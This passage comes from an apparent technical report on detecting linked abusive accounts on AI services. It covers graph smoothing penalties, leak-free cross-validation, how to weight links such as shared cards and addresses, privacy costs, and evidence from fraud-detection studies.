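Under the squared penalty, the shift grows in proportion to the gap between the accounts, while under the absolute penalty one link can move an account by at most λw/2, however extreme the other account is. This bound applies to each link separately, so twenty links of this kind could still move an account by 2. In a logistic fit, the pull of each link is bounded too, but the shift also depends on how strongly the labels constrain the score.

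The absolute penalty is stronger than the squared penalty for small gaps. In the table's top row, it moves both accounts to exactly 0, where they stay if λ rises further. Hallac and colleagues use this property to find clusters. As λ grows, linked nodes merge into groups with identical values, until at some finite λ every node in the connected graph has the same value. The accounts at +3 and −3 merge at a λ of 6, whereas the squared penalty never makes them exactly equal.

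A new node gets the weighted median of its neighbours' values instead of their average. If a new account has five links of equal weight, four to accounts with an α of 0 and one to an account with an α of 5, the average is 1 and the median is 0. Using the median protects an innocent customer who once shared an address with an offender, but it also means that a single link has no effect when it is real evidence of misuse.

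Hallac and colleagues tested the network lasso on 1,000 nodes from 20 hidden groups. Each node had only 25 examples for training a classifier with 51 parameters, and about 28% of the links joined nodes from different groups. Training a separate classifier for each node gave 65.9% accuracy on new examples, and training a single classifier for all nodes gave 57.1%. The network lasso reached 86.7% at its best λ. Links can therefore help a great deal even when more than a quarter of them join different groups, but the test didn't include the squared penalty, so it doesn't show that the absolute penalty is better.

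Li and colleagues prefer the squared penalty because the absolute one makes what they consider a strong assumption, that values are constant within groups, and takes much more computing. Their first objection is weaker for accounts under common control, since ten accounts run by one operator plausibly share one hidden risk. Risk is more likely to vary gradually among people who merely resemble each other, so the squared penalty fits them better. Hallac and colleagues solved a problem with 100 million unknowns in about 14 minutes, but their graph had only 2,000 nodes, each with a very long list of values, so the result is weak evidence about computing time for a service with millions of accounts.

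### Choosing λ without leaking the answers

Neither penalty determines how large λ should be, and the best value varies by dataset. *Graph-Spectral Flow Matching for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports tests of a similar smoothing weight on four time-series datasets. The best weight was around 0.5 for one dataset and near 4 for two others, while a weight of 8 clearly made detection worse.

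The provider usually chooses λ by cross-validation. It divides its labelled accounts into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine of them and predicts the labels in the tenth. It repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then averages the errors. It does this for every candidate λ and chooses the one with the lowest average error.

How the provider divides linked accounts affects what the test measures. Suppose a ring has ten accounts and the provider assigns accounts to the ten parts at random. When one member of the ring is in the test part, about eight of the other nine are in the training data with the label "guilty", and the model can get the answer right by copying that label along a link. The test then measures how well the model completes a ring that the provider has already mostly caught, and the provider ends up choosing the λ that suits this easy task. To test the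 model on a ring it has never seen, the provider must hold out all ten accounts together.

Li and colleagues chose λ using random parts and report that this worked very well. Random parts suited their task because they were predicting a student's behaviour when most of the student's friends had already answered the survey. For the marijuana test they chose λ on a different school, which is close to holding out a whole cluster.

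Holding out whole clusters also reveals a limit of network-penalised prediction. If a new ring has no links to any labelled account, its members all get an α of 0, so the model scores them on their features alone. The provider can still smooth those scores within the ring, and can tune the λ for this smoothing on held-out rings.

The provider has to decide carefully what counts as a cluster and leave hubs out when it draws the boundaries. The results are also less precise, because a provider that knows of 30 guilty networks has only three in each of ten parts, and the results may vary widely depending on which three they are.

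Lei, Shen and Song (2026) warn in *A Multi-Scale Graph Learning Framework with Temporal Consistency Constraints* that random splits can also leak future information into the training data, through accounts that appear repeatedly and through overlapping neighbourhoods. They train on earlier periods and test on later ones. An AI service would do best to test on later networks that have no members in the training data.

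### Neighbour averages as features for a tree model

A simpler way to use links is to turn them into ordinary features. The provider calculates a few numbers for each account, such as how many links it has, the average of its neighbours' own scores and the share of those neighbours that have been banned. It then adds these numbers as columns in the model's training table.

The model is often a set of boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and each new tree corrects the earlier trees' errors. Such a model can learn that banned neighbours matter only for accounts less than a week old, or that neighbours are uninformative beyond a certain number of links. It also doesn't have to assume homophily, since it can learn that guilty accounts have unusually harmless neighbours if that is true in the training data.

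The benefit depends on the type of fraud. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) added link statistics to a tree model for simulated mobile payments. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and reaches 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.768 without the link features and 0.761 with them. Most of the simulated fraud resembled the takeover of a single account, which leaves little for links to reveal. Sharma then planted 40 rings, each with five accounts and six fraudulent transfers. The model without link features caught 30 of the 39 planted transfers in the test data, and the model with them caught all 39.

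The test that produced that perfect score had the leak described above. Sharma split the data by transfer rather than by ring, so for each test transfer, on average about four of the other five transfers in its ring were available for training. As Sharma says, the experiment doesn't test detection of unseen rings.

Features based on neighbours' labels are especially risky for a provider that bans whole networks at once. In last year's records, every member of a banned network has banned neighbours, even though none of them did the day before the ban. A model trained on those records would learn that banned neighbours are a nearly perfect sign of guilt, and would then miss the next network entirely. *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a sensible safeguard. When its method calculates the share of recent sessions that have an identifier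 in common with known fraud, it counts only fraud whose label would have arrived by then, allowing for a fixed delay.

Some datasets don't permit this check. *Beyond Node Attributes* (2026) reports that statistics about an account's transactions improved detection of phishing accounts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and that most of the gain in one tree-based model came from a single feature. The data have no timestamps, so part of the gain may come from transactions that happened after a real detector would have had to decide.

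### Graph neural networks as learned averaging

With neighbour averages, an engineer decides what to average. A graph neural network learns this from the labels. Each account starts with its list of features, and in every round (or layer) the network calculates a new list:

new list = σ(W × own list + U × weighted average of the neighbours' lists)

W and U are tables of numbers that the network learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. After the last round, a small classifier turns each account's list into a probability of guilt. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) explains that k rounds bring in information from up to k links away, and that because all accounts use the same learned tables, a trained network can also score accounts and graphs that were not in its training data.

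If the lists held only a risk score, W and U were fixed and σ left its input unchanged, each round would be a weighted average. The learned tables W and U let the network combine features instead of scores. For instance, it might learn that an account is suspect when its neighbours send prompts with the same structure at different hours.

Repeated averaging can erase the differences between linked accounts. In the worked example of smoothing, three linked accounts have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. If each account's new score is the plain average of all three, every account has a score of 0.5 after one round, and later rounds can't recover which one was suspicious. The smoothing formula avoids this at moderate λ because each account's own score keeps its weight throughout.

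Researchers call this loss over-smoothing. *Graph Neural Network with One-side Edge Sampling for Fraud Detection* (2026) describes it as all nodes' features collapsing to a fixed point, and proposes removing some links during training to reduce it. A standard measure of over-smoothing is the Dirichlet energy, which *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) defines with the same formula as the squared link penalty. In the example, the energy drops from 0.72 to 0 in one round. Designers of deep graph networks have to keep the energy from falling to zero, even though network-penalised prediction keeps it low on purpose.

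### A fraud model with a smoothing term

Some models combine a graph network with a link penalty. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph–Based Financial Fraud Detection with Calibrated Risk Scoring and Structural Regularization*, used a public set of about 590,000 online card transactions. Each transaction is a node, and links join transactions with details in common, such as a card number, address or device. A graph network with three rounds turns each transaction into a list of numbers h, and training minimises

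classification error + λ Σ aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where aᵢⱼ is the weight of a link and the double bars stand for the distance between two lists. The classification error gives extra weight to the rare fraud cases. The penalty therefore draws the internal descriptions of linked transactions together, and their risk scores only indirectly.

The model outperformed seven other methods on every measure. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the best competitor. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed fraud rates by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.05 for the best competitor.

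These results don't show that the smoothing term helped, because Nie and colleagues published no result with λ set to zero, which would have removed the term. They did vary the length of the lists and the dropout rate (the share of values that training switches off at random). All seven competitors also used graphs, so the comparison can't show what links add to a model without them. If the reported precision of 0.92 and recall (the share of fraud caught) of 0.91 refer to the fraud cases, they fit the reported accuracy of 0.93 only if roughly 40% of the test transactions were fraudulent. Precision would be much lower on a service where misuse is rare.

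*Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering* (He, Gan and Yu, 2026) describes a model that smooths with filters instead of a penalty. One filter works on the real links and can preserve sharp differences between neighbours. The other averages over artificial links between nodes with similar features. Boosted trees then classify the nodes using the output of both filters. In an ablation on four financial datasets, removing any of these three parts made the model worse, and removing the trees hurt performance most.

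A second comparison kept the trees and changed only their input. The figures are average precision:

| Input to the trees | Company accounts | Card payments | Bitcoin | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, no links | 0.425 | 0.750 | 0.757 | 0.027 |
| Output of a standard graph network | 0.216 | 0.617 | 0.505 | 0.032 |
| Output of the full model | 0.454 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.035 |

On three of the four datasets, trees that ignored the links beat trees that used a standard graph network's output by a wide margin. The test puts the graph network at some disadvantage, because its output replaced the original features instead of being added to them. Even so, the full model scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the trees without links. Lei and colleagues also found models without links hard to beat when the features were already informative. A provider should therefore compare any linked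 model with the best model it can build without links, and keep the original features in both.

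## What links two accounts of an AI service, and how much should each link count?

Every method for spreading suspicion needs the links and their weights as input, so the provider has to derive both from its records. A good way to set a weight is to estimate how much a shared item raises the probability that one operator runs both accounts.

### Seven kinds of record

Few people let strangers pay with their card, so a shared payment method is usually strong evidence that two accounts are connected. In 2026, Anthropic reported shared payment methods among accounts that it attributes to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Virtual cards weaken this link, because an issuer can give one customer many card numbers. Anthropic found virtual-card payments in a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, another Chinese company.

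A device or browser fingerprint is a combination of details, such as screen size, browser version and installed fonts, that identifies one device fairly reliably, though two new phones of the same model may have the same fingerprint. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, includes "probabilistic identifiers" in the technical data that the company may use to investigate abuse. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, the July 2026 version also lists device and connection information.

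The network address is the easiest link to record but often the hardest to interpret, because it may belong to a home, a university or a cloud server that relays requests for thousands of customers. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its restrictions through "obfuscated third-party routers". OpenAI would then see the router's address instead of the user's.

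On a business plan, the provider also knows which accounts belong to the same organisation. Shared membership shows who administers the accounts, but two employees or students may have nothing else in common. An organisation can also be a front. When Anthropic shut down a network of fake dating apps, it banned what it called a "fleet of throwaway organizations" along with the accounts.

Request metadata can be more revealing than any of these links. Anthropic used it to trace some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and also found metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which details matched, so outsiders can't judge how strong the match was.

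The other two kinds of link come from behaviour. Accounts may synchronise their requests, as DeepSeek's did, or send nearly the same prompts. In Alibaba's campaign, software added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists network addresses and device identifiers among the data the company uses to detect abuse. For the same purpose, the policy allows the company to use payment details, prompts, and records of when and how people use the service. The policy covers consumers and excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, such as API requests.

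| Link | What Anthropic has disclosed | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | Has used it in an investigation | Collects it and may use it |
| Device or browser fingerprint | Collects device identifiers and may use them | Uses device identifiers |
| Network address | Has used it in an investigation | Uses it |
| Organisation membership | Has banned groups of organisations behind one operation | Can cut off a whole organisation |
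| Request metadata | Has used it in an investigation | Collects it and may use it |
| Timing | Has used it in an investigation | Collects it and may use it |
| Similar prompts | Has used them in an investigation | Monitors content and may use it |

Neither company appears to have published how much weight it gives to each link, or whether it calculates smoothed scores at all.

### From shared items to links between accounts

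BiRank works directly on a graph that links accounts to the items they share. *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, recommends building such a graph from email addresses, phone numbers, devices and billing addresses. Other methods need direct links between accounts.

In *EvilCohort*, Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015) used shared network addresses to find email accounts controlled by botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one criminal's control. They linked two accounts if both had sent email from the same address on a given day, and set the weight of the link to the number of addresses the accounts shared.

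In general, the provider can give each item k its own value vₖ, and calculate

wᵢⱼ = the sum of vₖ over all items k that accounts i and j both used.

Stringhini and colleagues give every shared item a value of 1. Suppose accounts A and B share a card that nobody else uses, and both also use a library's address, as do C and 97 other accounts. Under this method, the link between A and B has a weight of 2, and the link between A and C has a weight of 1. If each item's value is instead 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of accounts that use it, the card has a value of 1 and the address 1/99. The link between A and B then has a weight of about 1.01, and the link between A and C about 0.01, which is much closer to what most investigators would conclude.

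The conversion links every pair of accounts that share a hub, so a hub with n accounts produces n(n − 1)/2 links. The library's 100 accounts produce 4,950. Anthropic found a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. If 20,000 accounts used a single address, they would produce almost 200 million links, compared with 20,000 in the graph of accounts and items.

Converting a graph of accounts and the items they share into a graph of accounts alone discards information. Three accounts that once used the same library form a triangle of links, but so do three accounts where A and B share a card, B and C share a device, and A and C share a home address. The first triangle rests on one fact and the second on three, so a provider should store the items that produced each link.

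To reduce false links, Stringhini and colleagues considered only accounts that had used more than a set number of addresses in a day. With this threshold at 2, their system flagged 135,602 accounts, of which they counted 9.1% as false positives. Raising the threshold to 10 reduced false positives to 1.7%, but the system found only about 10% of the known spam accounts, down from more than half. These false positive rates may be too low, because the researchers counted every account in a group as malicious if at least 10% of the group were known spammers.

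### How much a shared item proves

Before looking at any records, the provider can estimate the prior odds that two accounts have the same operator. It then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each item the accounts share. This ratio is the probability of the match if one operator runs both accounts, divided by its probability if different operators run them.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, or one pair in 10,000. The likelihood ratios here are invented, but they show how much depends on the item:

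- A shared payment card is 30,000 times likelier under common control. The odds become 30,000 to 9,999, or about 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.
- A shared cloud address is 50 times likelier under common control. The odds become 50 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.5%.

Even with a likelihood ratio of 50, 199 of every 200 pairs of accounts that share the cloud address would have different operators. The prior odds of a shared operator are so low that only a very large ratio can make one likely.

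If one account in a pair is a proven offender, we can use these probabilities to estimate how likely the other is to be guilty. The estimate assumes that 0.1% of all accounts are guilty, that one operator's accounts are all guilty or all harmless, and that an account with a different operator is no more likely to be guilty than average. An account that shares the offender's card then has about a 75% chance of being guilty. One that shares only the cloud address has about a 0.6% chance, which is six times the average but still very low.

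The provider can estimate likelihood ratios from closed investigations by comparing how often a match occurred in pairs of accounts with one operator and in pairs with two. Ratios based on these investigations alone tend to be too high, sometimes far too high, because investigators mostly look into pairs that already seem suspicious. Their files therefore contain few of the families and colleagues who share a card without anyone noticing.

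### When two matches are one piece of evidence

The ratios for a shared card and a shared cloud address can be multiplied only if the two matches are independent, both among pairs of accounts with one operator and among pairs with two. If they are, two accounts that share both have a combined ratio of 30,000 × 50 = 1.5 million. This gives odds of about 150 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%, that the same operator runs both.

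Suppose two colleagues work independently but pay with the same company card and send their requests through the same company cloud server. Their shared employer explains both matches, so the second ratio, for the shared address, should be calculated only among pairs that already share a card. If 60% of such pairs with one operator share an address, and 40% of those with separate operators do, the ratio is 1.5 instead of 50. The shared address then raises the odds of a single operator from 3 to 4.5, and the probability from 75% to 82%.

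A provider that multiplied the original ratios would expect to be wrong about fewer than one pair in a hundred, but would actually be wrong about 18 in a hundred. If it has enough investigated cases, it can avoid this error by estimating one ratio for the combination of card and address. Otherwise, it can count just the strongest of several related matches, which ignores some evidence but rarely exaggerates it.

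Repeated matches of the same kind can also make a link look stronger than it is. Two accounts that share ten network addresses look very suspicious if each address counts separately, but they may belong to people behind one household router whose internet provider keeps changing its address. Stringhini and colleagues suspected that this explained many of the groups they wrongly flagged. The false groups averaged nine accounts, while the malicious groups had 370 or more.

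Stripe advises scoring accounts by "the number and strength of connections", but four strong links should count as four only if they could have arisen separately.

### Why hubs need a discount, and when the discount misleads

The likelihood ratio also shows how far to discount a hub. Suppose n of a service's N accounts use a certain address. If two accounts have separate operators who choose addresses independently, both use this one with probability (n/N)². If they have the same operator, the first account uses it with probability n/N, and the second then uses it too with some probability c, which measures how often operators reuse an address. The likelihood ratio is

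c(n/N) ÷ (n/N)² = cN/n.

Doubling the number of accounts on an address halves the evidence it provides about any one pair. With a million accounts and c = ½, the ratio is 5,000 for an address with 100 accounts and 50 for one with 10,000, like the cloud address in the example. The formula overstates the evidence from shared addresses at places such as libraries, because people from the same town don't choose their library independently.

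If each link is weighted by the probability of common control, many tiny weights can together outweigh an account's own score in the smoothing formula. An account on the cloud address has 9,999 neighbours there, each with a weight of 0.005, for a total of about 50. At λ = 1, its own score has a weight of only 1. If its own score is 0.9 and the accounts on the address average 0.1, its smoothed score is 0.12.

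If each account's links through the address have equal weights that sum to 1, the smoothed score rises to 0.5. That is still a large drop from the original 0.9, given that the address is almost no evidence of who the operator is. When an item is such weak evidence, it is better to delete its links, which leaves the account's score at 0.9.

But a provider that discounts every item shared by many accounts can miss the largest operators. According to Anthropic, the people behind the fake dating apps sent their requests through a proxy address in the United States. If an operator runs every account through one such address, the address is excellent evidence that the accounts are linked, yet the provider discounts it more as the operator adds accounts.

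*Linked accounts*, documentation from Rupt, which sells account-fraud detection, treats a link as more suspicious when more accounts share it, the opposite of a hub discount. Its scoring gives a shared fingerprint more points than a shared address. A handful of accounts on one fingerprint might belong to a family, but Rupt regards dozens as a sign of someone evading bans.

Each approach suits some items. Only so many people can take turns at one computer, so a large number of accounts on it soon rules out most innocent explanations, apart from shared machines such as those in libraries. Thousands of strangers may use one mobile network's address, so finding many accounts on that address means little. The provider therefore needs to know how many unrelated people normally share that kind of item before it can tell whether a high count weakens or strengthens a link.

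### How evidence ages

Two accounts that used the same home IP address within an hour of each other probably belong to one household. If the uses were six months apart, the internet provider may have given the address to another customer in between, so a match should count for less as the gap between the two uses grows. How long ago the match happened matters less, since an operator who ran both accounts last year may well still run both.

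Rupt uses a fixed window and counts every user seen on an address in the last 180 days. This is simple, but a match on day 179 counts in full and one on day 181 not at all. A half-life gives a gradual decline. If addresses change hands at a steady rate, with half of them doing so every seven days, the probability that an address still has the same holder after t days is ½^(t/7). The likelihood ratio is then

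1 + (original ratio − 1) × ½^(t/7).

An address's ratio of 50 would fall to about 13 after a gap of 14 days. The ratio falls towards 1, the value for no evidence. It should not fall to 0, because that would count an old match as proof that the accounts have different operators.

A card number usually stays with its owner for years, so its half-life should be much longer. The provider also has to keep the identifiers of banned accounts long enough to recognise an operator who returns. In one case, Anthropic found that an operator regained access within days of a ban and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

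### Shared control and similar behaviour

Cards, devices and login records are evidence of who controls an account, while prompts and timing are evidence of what the account does. The likelihood ratio for a match in prompts or timing depends on how many unrelated people do the same. Identical wording from two accounts may mean that one person wrote both prompts, but popular coding tools attach the same standard instructions to every user's requests. A widely used prompt is therefore a hub that connects many unrelated accounts, as a library's address does.

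OpenAI had to judge whether an influence operation that had used ChatGPT to make a cartoon of President Trump was connected to an earlier operation. The X account that posted the cartoon also posted images that fake accounts from the earlier operation had shared. OpenAI decided that this overlap strengthened the impression of a connection but did not conclusively establish one. That seems right, since anyone can copy a public image.

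Timing can also make unrelated accounts look linked. When Anthropic released a new model, accounts it attributes to the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch would be strong evidence of a link only if the accounts moved together in a way that most others didn't, for example by redirecting the same fraction of their requests in the same minute.

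Behavioural evidence becomes more useful when a proxy reseller controls the accounts. One relay account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its operator's logins led to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The logins identify the reseller's other accounts, but they can't show which customer sent a request. Similar prompts might connect one customer's requests across several of those accounts. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy traffic to a specific organisation instead of banning the accounts one at a time. That attribution probably requires both login and behavioural evidence.

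A provider that keeps a separate weight for each kind of link can use links of control to decide which accounts one party runs, and links of behaviour to decide which requests are part of the same plan. Adding all the evidence into one weight loses this distinction.

### The privacy cost

A provider has to record every user's cards, devices and addresses to find a few operators. The graph built from these records shows who lives together, who works in the same office and who stayed at the same hotel, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's policy also allows it to keep data about banned accounts for security reasons. It can receive information from security partners too, so some links may involve data the user never gave to OpenAI.

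The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic may now ask some users for identity documents and a selfie, from which it can derive a face template. A company spokesperson said this applies to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged. A face is a far more durable identifier than a card, so it is better evidence but also more harmful if it leaks.

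Stripe recommends hashing identifiers, or replacing each one with a scrambled code that is the same every time for the same input. The provider can then detect a match without storing the original. Hashing protects network addresses poorly unless it also uses a secret key, because the older, still common kind of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a thief could try them all. Hashing also doesn't hide the graph of who is linked to whom.

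Collecting less data leaves a provider with less evidence of misuse. Some business customers use a service under zero data retention, where the provider doesn't store their prompts. Anthropic describes a platform that used such a service to hide what its customers were asking, which left no stored prompts to compare later. The likelihood ratios can help a provider decide which data to keep. In the example of the two colleagues, recording the address as well as the card raised the probability of common control only from 75% to 82%, so for pairs like theirs, a provider that already has the card loses little evidence by not keeping the address.

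## Do offenders cluster, and has following their links worked in fraud detection?

Guilt-by-association scoring helps only if guilty accounts link to each other more often than they would by chance. Researchers have tested this assumption on insurance claims, webmail accounts and social networks, and most of their results support it. But some of the offender labels came from investigators who were already following links, which can make offenders look more clustered than they are.

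### How to measure homophily

A simple measure is the share of links that join accounts with the same label. If m₁₁ links join two guilty accounts, m₁₀ join a guilty account to a harmless one and m₀₀ join two harmless accounts, the share is

(m₁₁ + m₀₀) ÷ (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₀).

Two better measures compare the counts with what chance would produce. Suppose g of a service's n accounts are guilty and the graph has M links. A random pair of accounts then has a link with probability

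ρ = 2M ÷ [n(n − 1)].

The guilty accounts form g(g − 1)/2 pairs with each other and g(n − g) pairs with harmless accounts. Campo and Antonio use these numbers to define

- dyadicity = m₁₁ ÷ [ρ × g(g − 1)/2]
- heterophilicity = m₁₀ ÷ [ρ × g(n − g)].

Both equal about 1 if links have nothing to do with guilt. Under homophily, dyadicity is above 1 and heterophilicity is below 1.

For example, a service might have 1,000 accounts, 50 of them guilty, and 5,000 links. Suppose 120 links join two guilty accounts, 300 join a guilty account to a harmless one, and 4,580 join two harmless accounts. Here ρ is about 0.01, so chance would produce about 12 links between guilty accounts and 475 between guilty and harmless ones.

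| Measure | In this graph | If links ignored guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of same-label links | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Dyadicity | 9.8 | 1 |
| Heterophilicity | 0.63 | 1 |

The same-label share of 0.94 is barely above the chance level because most links join two harmless accounts, so it does not by itself show strong homophily. If the guilty accounts kept the same number of links but had only harmless neighbours, the share would still be 0.89, while dyadicity would fall from 9.8 to 0.

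Dyadicity can also be misleading, because it is calculated as if every account were equally likely to have links. If each guilty account had 20 links, twice the average, chance alone would give a dyadicity of about 4. Heterophilicity would also rise, to about 1.9, so a provider that checks both numbers can tell that the guilty accounts are well connected in general and aren't especially likely to link to each other.

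A high average may also come from a single ring. Sixteen accounts that all share one card have exactly 120 links among themselves, so one such ring could account for every guilty-to-guilty link in the example. The other 34 offenders would then have no guilty neighbours, and following links from the ring would never lead directly to any of them. The share of guilty accounts with at least one guilty neighbour is therefore also worth measuring, and in this case it is only 32%.

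### Insurance claims

The motor-insurance study by Óskarsdóttir and colleagues, which introduced BiRank to fraud detection, used about six years of claims from one insurer. Among pairs of investigated claims that shared two people, such as the policyholder and the broker, both claims were fraudulent in 71% of pairs, neither was in 16%, and only one was in 12%. If fraud in one claim were independent of fraud in the other, about 35% of pairs would have had only one fraudulent claim, given the fraud rate in these pairs.

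This is evidence of homophily, but some of these pairs may come from a single incident in which several people filed claims together. An investigator who decides that the accident was staged would label both claims as fraud, so the pair would count one finding twice.

Óskarsdóttir and colleagues also compared claims linked to fraudulent claims with claims linked to ones that investigators had cleared. Among claims that shared a party with a fraudulent claim, 0.269% were known frauds, compared with 0.154% among those that shared a party with a cleared claim. One shared party further out, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.0894% and 0.0884%. The more distant group probably includes many claims connected only by coincidence, through an expert or broker with thousands of cases, and BiRank gives such links less weight. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a claim as suspicious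 because it is several links away from a fraud.

To test whether links improve detection, they spread suspicion from frauds in the first five years and tried to identify frauds in the most recent year. The table gives each model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random fraudulent claim above a random other claim (random guessing would give 0.5). It also gives the share of known frauds among the 10% of claims the model ranked highest.

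| Information in the model | AUROC | Known frauds in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and policyholder only | 0.662 | 21% |
| BiRank scores only | 0.660 | 28% |
| Other facts about the neighbourhood only | 0.719 | 33% |
| Everything | 0.792 | 38% |

Adding network information to the ordinary claim data raised the share of frauds in the top tenth from 21% to 38%. Not all of this substantial gain came from links to known frauds. The network information also includes the number of parties involved in a claim and the number of other claims those parties have, and both counts had large effects in the final model. A claim with many parties may be suspicious even if none of them is connected to a known fraud.

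Most of the claims in the top tenth were still not known frauds. Known frauds made up about 7% of them, compared with about 1.8% of the whole test sample. The 7% share would be lower in the insurer's full records, because the sample left out most of the claims that nobody had investigated.

### Email accounts behind botnets

A criminal who runs a botnet has a limited number of infected computers and email accounts, so the same computers tend to log in to the same accounts. Stringhini and colleagues' EvilCohort system relies on this overlap to link accounts through shared network addresses.

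The EvilCohort paper identified about 170,000 accounts that had sent a lot of spam in one day of data from a large webmail service. About 39% of these had used only one IP address, so a method that looks for many shared addresses could not detect them. However, the webmail service usually suspended single-address accounts within a day, while accounts with many addresses could survive for a week. EvilCohort was therefore most useful for the accounts existing defences were slowest to catch.

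Many honest people also use several addresses, such as at home, at work and on a phone. When Stringhini and colleagues flagged every account that had used at least ten addresses, 32% of the flagged accounts were false positives. Requiring the accounts to form a group with shared addresses reduced this to 1.7% and still caught 93% of the malicious accounts that the simpler rule caught. Both methods used the same address records, so the comparison is good evidence that the links themselves helped.

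Over five months, EvilCohort flagged 1.2 million accounts in 17,803 groups. Of these, 59% had sent at least one email that the service's own filter marked as spam on the day they were flagged. The other 41%, about half a million accounts, could be abusive accounts that the filter missed or innocent accounts flagged by mistake. Stringhini and colleagues put potential false positives at only 1.9%, but they count a whole group as malicious if at least 10% of its members are known spammers, so up to nine in ten members of a group could be innocent without adding to the error rate.

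They also inspected 100 random groups by hand and found signs of automation or possible abuse in all of them. In one group, every username consisted of two dictionary words and a four-digit number. The inspection is better evidence than the 10% rule because it doesn't depend on the links, although it covered only groups the system had already flagged.

A second test used eight days of logins at four social networks. EvilCohort found 83 groups with 111,647 accounts, almost all of them on the largest network. On two of the smaller networks it found only pairs of accounts, and on the third it found nothing. Nobody had labelled these accounts, so the researchers checked the groups' behaviour. The largest group lacked the daily rhythm of human users, and many of the smaller ones had regular bursts of logins. Only five groups resembled ordinary users, and the researchers concluded that the largest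 of those five consisted of hijacked accounts that their owners were still using.

### Fake accounts at Tuenti

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. A Sybil is one of several fake identities that the same person controls. SybilRank starts from accounts that staff have verified as real, instead of from known offenders. It scores each account by how likely a short random walk along friendships is to reach it from these trusted accounts, adjusted for the account's number of friends. If fakes have few friendships with real accounts, the walk seldom reaches them, so the accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

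Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's full network of 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. Staff then inspected 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000 in the ranking. All the sampled accounts in the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% of the 400 sampled from the lowest 200,000, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected because of user reports were fake. The researchers estimated that staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with SybilRank and 10,300 hours with user reports.

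Precision fell quickly beyond the first 200,000 accounts, to about 50% and then 10%, because SybilRank rated fakes that had befriended many real users as less suspicious. The researchers also inspected a random sample of the whole network to estimate how many fakes SybilRank missed, but a confidentiality agreement kept them from publishing the estimate. So the published results show that SybilRank's top suspects were mostly fake, but not what share of Tuenti's fakes it found.

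SybilRank did much worse in a later test at Tuenti. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, ran it on a 2014 snapshot and found that only 43% of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. Their own system, which gives less weight to the friendships of users who seem likely to accept a fake's request, reached 95%. They attribute SybilRank's drop to two choices in the original test. It had removed many of the links of accounts with more than 800 friends, some of which were fakes with many real friends, and it had included dormant accounts, while the new test covered only accounts in daily use. Boshmaf and colleagues had an interest in showing that SybilRank could be beaten, but their explanation is plausible, and active fakes matter most to a provider.

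Tuenti also suited a method that follows links, because people could join only by invitation. Every fake therefore had at least one link, to the account that invited it. Cao and colleagues note that on RenRen, a Chinese network without this rule, 70% of the fakes in another study had no links to other fakes.

Friendship is also better evidence because the other person must accept it. In *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) give this as a main reason for using graphs, since someone running a fake account can write any profile but can't make real people accept friend requests. An offender on an AI service can share a network address with thousands of strangers without their consent, so results from friendship networks may overstate how well the method would work there.

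*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that scores new accounts by which users they send friend requests to and whether those users accept. It reached an AUROC above 0.9 for accounts that had sent only a few requests. However, AUROC can be high even when a model's top suspects are all innocent. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that ranks ten offenders in positions 11 to 20 out of 1,000. Its AUROC is 0.99, but a reviewer who checked the first ten accounts would find no offenders.

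### Do graph models beat simpler ones?

*GADBench* compares 29 models on ten real datasets, including fake reviews, overdue loans and suspicious social media accounts. Offenders or other anomalies make up between 1.3% and 21.8% of the nodes, depending on the dataset. Tang and colleagues tested graph neural networks and two sets of decision trees that received each node's own features and simple summaries of its neighbours' features. The trees outperformed the graph neural networks, including those designed for this kind of task. Most of the standard graph networks did poorly, and the specialised ones needed careful tuning.

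More recent work mostly agrees. Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection*, observe that boosted trees on ordinary tables still dominate their field. They suggest this is because trees cope well with rare fraud and with a mixture of numbers and categories, while a graph network that averages over neighbours may lose useful information. For instance, it makes little sense to average several brands of car.

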